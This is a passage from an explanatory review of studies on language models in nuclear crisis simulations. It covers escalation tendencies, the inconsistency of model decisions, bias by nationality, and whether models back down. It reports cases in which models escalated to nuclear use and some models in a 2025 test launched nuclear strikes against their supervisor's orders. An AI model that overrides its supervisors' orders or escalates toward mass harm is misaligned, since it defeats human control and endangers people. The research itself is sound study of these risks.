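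Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data. Models learn from a literature that covers threats and resolve at length but has little on accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express doubts in private. The historical cases support this, since the best evidence of Khrushchev's and Nixon's doubts comes from closed meetings and a private diary. Historians have published these records, but training data drawn mostly from open sources will still contain far more threats than admissions like these.

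### Other simulations

Language models had already escalated in earlier war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual further training justified using them with "We have it! Let's use it." Peaceful moves were still more common than escalating ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). That paper also summarizes a 2025 test of 12 later models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

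The best comparison with people comes from *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 national security experts played out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and models simulated teams of players in the same crisis. The game did not include nuclear weapons. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices.

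Newer tests ask for single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later version of the Claude model in Payne's games. The models could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of those answers recommended a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and recommended no escalation in 58%. In Payne's games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon 95% of the time. The gap arises partly because his games gave each side many chances to use one, but the benchmark also had no territory to win.

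In the benchmark, Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

Other studies have found similar instability. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that rewording a crisis, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the same crisis in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

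### Whether models hold back for the same reasons

The calculation view is the easiest to see in the models' behaviour. In their written reasoning, the models weighed risks against gains, and GPT-5.2 held back or struck according to what it stood to lose. But only territory counted in the game, so the results don't show whether a model with more consequences to consider would drop a threat because the punishment was no longer worthwhile, as Khrushchev did.

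Payne's games cannot test whether opposition from others would restrain a model, because each model decided alone. The games had no voters, legislature or defence secretary writing critical memos, and the only allies would desert a leader who backed down. Lamparth and colleagues' finding about pacifists suggests that adding such people to a simulation might not restrain a model either, since it may play a cabinet that includes a dissenter like Laird much as it plays one without him. Outside simulations, a model's decisions may have to go through real people. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use.

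The evidence on whether models show revulsion at using nuclear weapons is mixed. In Payne's games the models mostly discussed tactical nuclear weapons as tools, without the horror that Tannenwald describes as part of the nuclear taboo. GPT-5.2 came closest to showing a scruple when it limited its strikes to military targets and explicitly avoided population centres. Nixon gave the same kind of reason in 1985 for rejecting nuclear targets in Vietnam. Historians have reason to doubt him, and a model's explanation of its own moves deserves similar caution.

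A moral objection should also hold when irrelevant details change. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test of newer models on his blog, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to kill 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 of its own. The model chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese, though a larger Claude model did not show this pattern. People's answers shift too, but in Press, Sagan and Valentino's survey they shifted with the odds of success, which matter to the decision.

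League and Dawson propose running a single model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only whether it has a set goal and whether it picks its moves from a list. That could show how much of the escalation comes from the rules. To find out why models drop threats, researchers would also have to let the target see a threat before answering it, let the threatener postpone, and include people who can object.
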